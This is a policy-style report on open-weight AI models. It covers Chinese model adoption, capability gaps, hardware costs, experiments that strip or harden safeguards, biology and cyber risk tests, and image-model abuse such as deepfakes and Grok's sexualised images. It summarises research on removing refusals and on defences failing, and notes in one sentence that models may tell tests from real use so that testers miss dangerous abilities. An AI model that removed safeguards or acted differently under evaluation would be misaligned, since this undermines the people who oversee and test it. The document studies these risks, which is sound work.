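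DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models, as Yeni Şafak reports. Its internal code-review system sends harder tasks to an American frontier model and simpler ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The company said this worked better and cost less than its previous system, according to OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model*. DoorDash treats the models' outputs as untrusted and checks their files against digital fingerprints. This check can detect changes made to a file after its release, but not anything harmful the developer trained into the model.

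Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and disclosed this only after the release. The open weights helped a smaller American company compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, but Composer 2 is closed, so Anysphere's customers cannot download it.

These cases are better evidence of why companies adopt Chinese models than of how many do, because all three companies had already discussed their use publicly. Price is clearly important. The committees found that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, though they did not estimate the cost of running an open model privately. The gap is smaller for the strongest models. The Hindustan Times reported that on a set of test tasks in July, DeepSeek's best model averaged $0.04 per task, Kimi K3 $0.95 and Anthropic's Fable $2.75.

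### Kimi K3 and its successor

At its launch in July 2026, Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model. It has 2.8 trillion weights, compared with 1.6 trillion for the previous leading Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. K3 divides most of its weights into 896 groups called experts and uses 16 of them for each token. Only about 104 billion weights are used at a time, so K3 is much cheaper to run than its size suggests.

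Moonshot AI reported that K3 came close to the best closed models on many tests. On DeepSWE, a coding test, K3 scored 67.5, Claude Fable 5 scored 70 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3. K3 beat both rivals on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, but Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on 35% of those tasks. Customers get the same fallbacks, so the result reflects the performance available to them, but it probably understates what Fable 5 could do without them.

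Moonshot published the weights of an improved version, K3.1 Pro, in early November. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line, it scored 65.7, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. On the science version of that test, it scored only 38.1, against Astra's 68.1. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that the model came thirteenth in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real working sessions, the highest place for an open model.

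### How far open models trail closed ones

Most recent estimates put the best open models two to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the method and the skill tested.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results. It used a generous test, counting an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the average gap was six months.

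Mozilla used the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It estimated a gap of about 4.4 months using data up to 1 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models gain

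1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075 doublings a month.

A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling for closed models, so open models would catch up in about 11 months. That forecast is doubtful because the average gap Epoch reports grew from three months in 2023–25 to four in early 2026. Open developers that rely on distillation also need a stronger model to learn from.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, counts the days between a closed model first reaching a score and the release of weights for an open model that matches it. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. These figures are for the day of release, and the lag grows until a better open model appears. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and its lag had grown to 93 days.

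The gap is wider for some skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that AISI estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

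Epoch's overall figure is probably too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on improving public scores. Closed laboratories also hold back some of their best models, so the gap between what the public can download and what those laboratories have is larger still.

None of these estimates measures a technical limit on open models. The best open models come mainly from China, and Chinese models, both open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If an American laboratory released the weights of its best model, the gap between open and closed models would nearly disappear.

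### What it takes to run one

The memory a model needs for its weights is

number of weights × bits per weight / 8 bytes.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at four bits (half a byte) each it needs 1.4 terabytes. The published files are slightly larger because the format also stores scaling factors for groups of weights. At the same precision, a model with 20 billion weights needs about 10 gigabytes.

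| Number of weights | Memory for weights at 4 bits | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary recent laptop |
| 20 billion | 10 GB | A good laptop |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | One data-centre chip |
| 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | At least eight of the newest data-centre chips |

All these models need some further memory for the text they are working on.

K3's design reduces computation but not memory use, because the model selects a different set of 104 billion weights for each token. Someone could store the weights on a laptop's drive and read them as needed, but each token would require reading about 52 gigabytes. A fast consumer drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so each token would take over seven seconds and a 1,000-token answer about two hours. Most people will therefore use K3 through a host.

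The gap of about four months applies only to people who use a host or own a lot of hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that, on the benchmark index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the top, and the best for a single graphics chip scored about 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch found that models for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year. Individuals can therefore be independent if they accept an older level of capability.

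### Training over the internet

If volunteers could train strong models together, people would depend less on large developers. The main obstacle is communication between the volunteers' computers. Ordinary training takes many thousands of steps, and the chips combine their updates after each one. For a model with 10 billion weights at two bytes each, one full update is 20 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

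Researchers at Google DeepMind reduced this problem in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo, in which each participant trains for hundreds of steps before sharing an update. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, on servers in several countries. In March 2026 the Covenant-72B project trained 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens and let anyone with suitable hardware join. By the rule of thumb used for the EU's threshold, that took

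6 × 7.2 × 10^10 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 calculations,

about a fortieth of what the largest Chinese models needed.

These projects show that a company can train a useful model without one large data centre. Contributors needed servers with several data-centre chips, so the projects do not show that ordinary people can do the same. Some projects also start from a large company's weights. Prime Intellect made its next model, INTELLECT-2, by further training a model from Alibaba.

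### Where power has spread and where it has moved

Power has spread most among those who use models. DoorDash can divide its work between an American and a Chinese model, and Airbnb can adapt Qwen without asking Alibaba. Both companies would have fewer options if every capable model were closed.

Hosting has spread too, though mainly among companies with data centres. In July, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest independent host charged $0.18, according to the Hindustan Times. Such competition limits what a developer can charge for its own open model. Moonshot's licence weakens this competition by requiring large hosts to negotiate with Moonshot first.

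Control over the training of open models has mostly moved from Meta to a few Chinese companies. Meta was the main supplier in early 2025, but a year later Alibaba led in downloads and DeepSeek led on OpenRouter. Users have gained alternatives to American closed models, but the supply of new open models depends on these Chinese companies, their investors and their government. If Alibaba stopped publishing, companies that build on Qwen would have to find another base model for future products.

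Open weights have done least to spread control over chips. K3's model card for Dell customers lists one compatible server, which uses Nvidia's B300 chips. An American company that switches from Claude to a private copy of Kimi may end up paying Nvidia instead of Anthropic.

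## Experiments on safeguards and dangerous capabilities

Experiments show fairly conclusively that people can remove an open-weight model's refusals at little cost. It is much less clear how much danger this adds. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection, but researchers have demonstrated this only in small models. In its own tests in 2025, OpenAI found that releasing one strong open model would add little risk, but open models have improved a great deal since then.

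### How easily refusals come off

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested altered versions of popular open models. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Financial Times used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions the original refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details.

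The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. That averages about 3,700 downloads per model, though the number of users may be far lower, as with other download counts. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, so newer models do not seem much harder to alter. Google replied that all open models have this problem and that it tests its own before launch.

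The newspaper's test shows how easily refusals can be removed, but it doesn't measure the total risk from these models or the marginal risk of releasing them. A model's answer to a dangerous question can be wrong, and information such as lethal doses is also available in reference works.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *TamperBench*, altering 21 open models in nine ways and running 40 trials of each combination to find the most damaging settings. An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were. Every model reached at least 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90, and a version of Llama with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 in a smaller trial, so larger size gave no protection.

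The researchers counted only alterations that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge by less than a tenth. The limit matters because crude tampering can leave a model that answers everything but knows little, which is not much use to an attacker. Without the limit, one Qwen model's score fell from 59% to 18%. The results for the 21 models show that attackers can usually remove the refusals and keep nearly all the ability.

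These experiments used models much smaller than the largest ones. Fine-tuning Kimi K3 takes far more hardware than altering Llama, but once one team has done it and shared the result, others don't need to repeat the work.

### Training models to resist tampering

Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. In one approach, the training program repeatedly attacks the model, measures how much harmful behaviour returns, and adjusts the weights so that the next attack restores less. Another approach, circuit breaking, scrambles the internal activity that harmful requests produce, so that the model cannot process those requests properly.

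Neither approach withstood attacks by Hossain and colleagues, who tested five published models with such defences, all based on the same version of Llama. The most resistant defence, which used simulated attacks, reduced the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to about 0.76. It also reduced the model's general knowledge score from about 45% to 18%. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, but some came from the model failing to follow the required answer format.

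The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to three other models or versions. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' knowledge scores to 7–9%, about the 10% expected from random guessing on a test with ten options per question, but average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed at 0.70 or more.

The defences did better against weak attacks. When the researchers limited the attacker to 64 training steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data, one well-tuned defence reduced the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Such training might therefore help a business avoid weakening its model's safeguards by accident, but it does little to stop someone from removing them deliberately.

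Claims of stronger resistance deserve some suspicion. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to make it accessible again. Data filtering removes dangerous documents before training, so the model never learns their contents and an attacker has to teach it the subject.

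*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of filtering on biology. A program searched every training document for terms linked to biological threats. If a document contained several, a small model classified it as one to keep or discard. This two-stage process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. The strictest filter skipped the second stage and discarded every document the search had flagged, 8% to 9% of the total.

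The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, which took 17 hours on two data-centre chips. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as the comparison defences, which were added after training.

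The team saw no loss of performance in unrelated subjects after filtering. In its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, said it was surprised that removing about 10% of the data did so little harm on most tests. But Casper and colleagues note that the filter also removed many harmless documents. A vaccine researcher may need some of that material, even if average scores barely change.

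The results depend on a public set of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virology, which is a questionable measure of dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested models without showing them the options. These changes make the measure more reliable, but a high score still does not show that a model can help someone make a weapon.

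Filtering also fails when an attacker supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues respond that someone who can already find the right document gains less from a model. This is reasonable when the attacker needs a simple fact, but less so when a capable model can combine many documents and explain where an experiment went wrong.

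Hostile training on more text might also succeed. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training's 550 billion, and a wealthy attacker could afford more. Finding enough relevant text could be harder than paying for the computing.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. To measure the effect of the halving, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. After both models were trained to stop refusing, they performed about equally well in biology.

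This is consistent with the success of *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a subject from half the available data. But it shows that a developer's statement that it filtered its data is weak evidence of safety unless the developer also reports what it removed and what the model still learned.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best on whole areas of science or engineering, and poorly on very narrow scientific topics and simple behaviour such as abusive language. They consider it an open question whether filtering can remove offensive hacking skills without removing defensive ones. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model without dangerous knowledge may be "naive" and fail to notice when someone is using it for harm.

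### Training dangerous knowledge into removable modules

Modular training lets a developer keep dangerous knowledge in parts of the model that can be deleted. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents the GRAM method, which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small module to every layer of a model. On virology text, for example, the training program always updates the virology modules but only sometimes updates the general weights, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the modules. On ordinary text, it updates the general weights and sometimes switches on a random module, so that general ability does not depend on which modules are present. The developer can later delete the virology modules and keep the rest.

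The researchers measured each model's knowledge of a subject by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to predict the subject equally well / its full training.

Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for subjects the developer keeps and 0 for those it removes. The first test used children's stories on 48 topics. Topics the researchers kept averaged 0.95, close to the 0.96 of separate models trained on filtered data. One topic they removed scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 with filtering. That is far from 0, probably because much of what helps a small model predict a story is general knowledge of language.

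A larger test used web pages, code and scientific papers, with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language as the sensitive subjects. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did. A method meant to erase knowledge after training did much worse, because a little fine-tuning restored most of what it had suppressed.

However, the attackers in this test had only about half a million tokens of text on each subject, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could partly restore the knowledge, as with filtered models. The experiment therefore shows that modular training can match filtering against a small attack, but it provides little evidence about a large one.

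The method also worked on models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subject. But Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better at that subject than the smaller ones. Even the largest had less than a five-hundredth as many weights as Kimi K3.

GRAM causes little loss of general ability and needs little extra computation. In the test with scientific papers, it used no more training computation than an ordinary model and at most 10% more active weights in the affected layers. With four modules, one training run can produce 16 versions of a model, whereas filtering requires a separate run for each version.

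A developer could delete the modules before publishing the weights and offer the complete model to vetted customers. Dario Amodei mentioned this research in his July response on open weights. But a developer that wants only an open version gains little from using GRAM instead of filtering if it can identify the dangerous documents, and more if it cannot. With half the labels missing, the removed subjects scored 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under filtering, because unlabelled virology text still tended to update the virology modules most.

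GRAM could therefore make publication safer while letting the developer decide who gets the most sensitive capabilities. People who worry mainly about misuse may welcome that, but it would not satisfy those who object to companies making such decisions. GRAM is also far from ready. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that no Claude model uses it and that the company is unsure whether any will. Some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate from useful knowledge, and nobody yet knows whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

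### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical experts, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly 0%, and then tried to improve its abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

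To judge total risk, OpenAI asked whether the altered model reached the level it calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's safety advisory group decided that the model did not reach this level in biology or cybersecurity, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). To judge marginal risk, the researchers compared the altered model with open models already available and with o3, a closed model OpenAI had placed below the High level.

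| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Solving problems with unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
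| Average of four tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |

The researchers concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do. They probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, because they did not give its rivals the same extra training. They may also have understated the total risk, since a real attacker could have better data or tools. OpenAI had a commercial reason to find the model safe enough to release, though SecureBio's involvement makes the biology results more credible.

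In cybersecurity, extra training hardly helped. The altered model still scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as wasting time or misusing tools. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts unnoticed, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention.

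Newer models have made these results outdated as a guide to open models in general. The marginal risk of gpt-oss itself has probably fallen, because attackers can now download stronger models. But the finding that gpt-oss added little risk in August 2025 is almost no evidence about the risk from Kimi K3. Wallace and colleagues warned that small increases in risk from successive releases could add up.

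### Cybersecurity tests of newer Chinese models

Open models did not remain weak in cybersecurity. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that they lagged closed models by four to seven months. This means they had caught up with closed models released between about December 2025 and March 2026, at least eight months after o3.

The institute's tests measure open models' total hacking ability and compare it with that of closed models. They show roughly how long keeping weights closed delays public access to a given level of skill. To estimate the marginal risk of a release, testers would also have to compare the model with the best open model already available and with the help attackers can get from closed services. The results also vary by developer, with GLM-5.2 doing better than DeepSeek V4-Pro.

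Price can make up for some lack of skill. At the institute's estimated prices, one long run on a practice network with Anthropic's model costs as much as about 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an invented figure, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.98^71 ≈ 0.76.

The closed model would need a 76% chance of success on its single attempt to match this. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and repeated failures on a defended network may alert the network's owner. Tests that report only a model's average success can still understate how much a cheap model could help an attacker who keeps trying.

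The July results are probably out of date, since K3.1 Pro is a generally stronger model. Moonshot has reportedly reduced its models' offensive hacking abilities, which could offset some of this improvement. Whether the reduction makes the open weights safer depends on how Moonshot achieved it, because removing a trained refusal is much easier than supplying missing knowledge.

### The trial with 153 novices

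Most biology tests ask models questions, but a person who wants to make a weapon has to work with real materials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of those tasks.

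This trial is better evidence about practical help than a model's test scores. The researchers published their plan in advance and had independent judges assess the results. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only a short period. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the people with AI help were more skilled to begin with.

A trial of this size can still miss important effects. If the groups were equal in size and half the people without AI completed a task, a difference of less than about 16 percentage points would usually not be statistically significant. If only 5% succeeded without AI, the trial would probably miss even a doubling to 10%. Because a pandemic would be so severe, even a small rise in the number of people able to cause one could be a serious risk.

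The trial measures how much AI improves novices' performance, so it comes closer to measuring marginal risk than the tests that compare models with experts. But it does not separate the effect of publishing weights from the effect of AI help in general. Publishing weights increases risk only if attackers get help that closed services would have denied them.

The result is probably out of date for newer models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. This uncertainty does not show that the models are dangerous, but it makes a reassuring result from mid-2025 a poor basis for releasing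 a much stronger model now.

### Leaky closed models and the distance from tests to harm

Closed models' safeguards also fail, and Anthropic admits that its own do. An experiment that removes an open model's safeguards therefore overstates the effect of publishing weights if the researchers assume that a closed model would have given no help.

What a closed service can add is a penalty for trying. Suppose, with invented figures, that each harmful request has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, and that the company closes the account after 10% of failed attempts. The chance that an attacker succeeds before losing the account is

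0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.34.

Without monitoring, the attacker could keep trying until a request succeeded. With three accounts, the chance of success rises to about 72%, so monitoring achieves little if the company cannot recognise a returning customer. The safety advantage of closed models therefore depends heavily on how well companies detect abuse and check identities. Refusal tests do not measure either of these.

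Success on these tests is also only weak evidence of real harm. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their biology tests as harmless stand-ins for important steps in an attack, and their simulated networks were simpler than real corporate networks. A model can excel at one step and still make little difference if another step, such as obtaining materials, stops most attackers.

However, Zhang cites the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. Testers may also fail to find the best way to use a model, while attackers with a permanent copy have years to look for it.

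A trial designed to inform the release decision directly would randomly assign novices either a closed model with its normal safeguards and monitoring or an open model with its refusals removed, then give both groups the same harmless laboratory tasks. The difference in success between the groups would estimate how much publishing the weights helps novices. Trained scientists would need a separate trial, because they can use advice that a novice could not follow.

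## Image models: what happened after wide release

Image generators provide the longest record of what people do with published weights. Since 2022 people have used them for much ordinary creative work and for serious abuse, mostly of women and girls. Keeping weights closed does not reliably prevent that abuse. In early 2026 the closed chatbot Grok produced millions of sexualised images in under two weeks. But Grok's owner could then restrict it, whereas nobody can withdraw an image model that people have already downloaded.

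### Stable Diffusion and its add-on files

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in two stages in August 2022. It first gave the model to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Within about two weeks, on 22 August, it published the weights for everyone, so the researchers had little time to report problems. The model ran on most recent consumer hardware, as Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) noted, and the licence allowed commercial use.

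Stable Diffusion's closest rival, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, was closed, which Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, called the crucial difference between the two. Law describes how OpenAI used what it learned from early users to strengthen its filters against sexual and violent images. Stability AI could not do the same for copies on other people's computers. A month after Stable Diffusion's release, Anna Eshoo complained about the model to the White House.

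Users soon wanted versions that could reproduce a particular style or character. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) made this cheap. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is a grid of d × d weights, LoRA learns two narrow grids, B with d × r numbers and A with r × d, and the adapted model uses

W + BA.

The correction needs 2dr numbers instead of d². With d = 1,000 and r = 10, that is 20,000 instead of a million. People can therefore share an adaptation as a small add-on file for a base model that others already have.

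Civitai, founded in 2022, became the largest site for these files. It had about 3 million registered users by November 2024 (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*). Its investors include Andreessen Horowitz, which later signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights.

### Models made to depict real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) provides the main count of models that depict real people. It found 34,439 models on Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity", with nearly 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. About 2,800 people had uploaded these models, and one of them had uploaded 975.

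The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they measured how available the tools were rather than how much abuse occurred. Creators tagged 14.5% of these models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude". The tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave creators a reason to avoid explicit tags.

Hawkins and colleagues also manually classified 15,349 of the more widely used models on Civitai and Hugging Face, based on their names and descriptions. The models were adaptations of either Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024.

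| Purpose of the adapted model | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Depicts a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Openly sexual | 411 (4%) | 208 (5%) |
| Both | 127 (1%) | 130 (3%) |
| Neither | 9,897 (90%) | 3,009 (69%) |
| Total | 10,991 | 4,358 |

Women were the subjects of 96% of the models that depicted real people, and the researchers found no sign that any subject had consented. The much higher share for Flux suggests that abuse can grow as models become better and easier to adapt.

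In a later study, *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found 23,947 models advertised for harmful purposes on eight sites. They counted a purpose as harmful if at least one of seven sites prohibits or restricts it, and they counted copies and new versions of a model separately. About 76% of the models were for sexual content, which is often legal, and 38% were for copyrighted characters and similar material. Only 935 were for images of real people. This does not show that such models became rarer after 2024, because the two studies searched in different ways.

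Counts of models made to depict one person also miss many victims. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from a section of the forum 4chan where people ask for sexual images. They judged 86% to be requests for fake sexual images of someone. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as classmates, colleagues and partners. It isn't clear from the requests whether the people who answered them used open or closed models.

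### Abuse images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images and works to remove them, assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). These figures imply that the number of still images fell by about a third, so the overall increase came entirely from videos.

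AI-generated material is still a small part of the charity's work. It appeared in 491 reports in 2025, up from 193 the year before, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). That was about 0.16% of the 312,030 reports of all kinds that the charity confirmed that year, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). These numbers depend on where analysts look and do not measure how much material exists in private. Some of the AI-generated images depict real children, including survivors of earlier abuse.

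Reports from children are also rising quickly. In the first half of 2026, British under-18s made 420 reports about sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

The IWF's totals do not separate images made with open tools from those made with closed ones. But Casper and colleagues, citing research from 2024 and 2025, write that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. This is strong evidence that publishing the weights of image models contributed to the harm, and it supports Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 judgement that open image models add considerable risk.

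### What people gained

Most of the adapted models that Hawkins and colleagues classified had no evident connection with real people or sexual content. Neither did about 46% of the 4,847 paid requests on Civitai from October 2023 to January 2025 that Ghosh and colleagues studied. People most often asked for fictional characters, but also for artistic styles, scenery, clothing or logos. Only 323 requests were for images or models of real people, and 24 of those were explicit, though users could have made something other than what they requested.

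About 62% of all the requests were for LoRA files, so users valued being able to adapt a model. Closed generators also serve artists, advertisers and architects, so publishing weights mainly adds customisation, private use and freedom from fees. Small companies gain too. Stability AI's head of public policy argued in IEEE Spectrum that they can adapt an open model without spending tens of millions of dollars to build one. He had an interest in saying so, but the number of adaptations supports his claim.

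The gains have not been shared evenly. Many artists object that developers trained image models on their work without permission, and some popular adaptations copy characters that other people own. Artists make the same complaint about the training data of closed generators, so withholding weights would not resolve it.

Researchers benefit from being able to run open-weight models themselves. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the adapted models alongside 18 unmodified ones to see whether they did what their creators advertised. Outsiders studying Grok had to rely on the images it posted publicly and could not see what people made in its private app.

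Nobody has a common measure for comparing a hobbyist's enjoyment with the injury to someone whose classmates share a fake sexual image of her. Counting harmless models is not enough to judge whether the release was worthwhile, because one harmful model can injure many people. The count does show that a general ban on open image models would have stopped much legitimate work.

### Grok and the limits of central control

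xAI runs its chatbot, Grok, on its own servers and could refuse any request. Users of X, the social network xAI owns, could ask Grok to alter a photograph, and it posted the result publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December 2025, after Elon Musk shared an image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that at least 41% of these images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They used two AI models to classify 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made over 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children.

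The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and used them to estimate a total of more than 23,000. Given sampling error alone, the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The group's definition of "sexualised" includes swimwear, so its figure cannot be compared with the IWF's count of criminal images. Neither estimate measured how many of the people depicted had consented.

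Central control helped once the company used it. On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it stopped the account from making images of real people in revealing clothing. But the app and website continued to make sexual images in private. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

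Governments also had a company to pressure. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January and secured further restrictions on Grok. In October it had still not decided whether X had broken the law, and gaps in the law prevented it from investigating how people made illegal images in the separate Grok app.

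The dispute shows that a closed model is only as safe as its operator chooses, or is forced, to make it. Hawkins and colleagues note that filters usually make sexual images of real people harder to produce with closed models, so Grok was not typical. Its connection to a large social network probably made the harm worse, because Grok produced the images and distributed them to the public in one step, while an open model on a home computer only produces them.

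### Cleaning data and removing files

The earliest step developers can take is to remove abuse images from the training data. Casper and colleagues describe this filtering as a widely accepted way to make models safer. It also avoids using victims' images to build a product. But filtering very large collections is expensive and error-prone, and, as with language models, someone can later train a model on what the developer left out. Filtering also offers little protection to adults, because many legitimate uses of an image generator require it to learn what people look like.

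Sharing sites can refuse to host harmful adaptations. Civitai's early rules prohibited sexual images of real people but not models that could make them. In August 2024 the site banned paid requests for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. Civitai enforced its rules about children more actively. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to make abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for making photorealistic images of minors.

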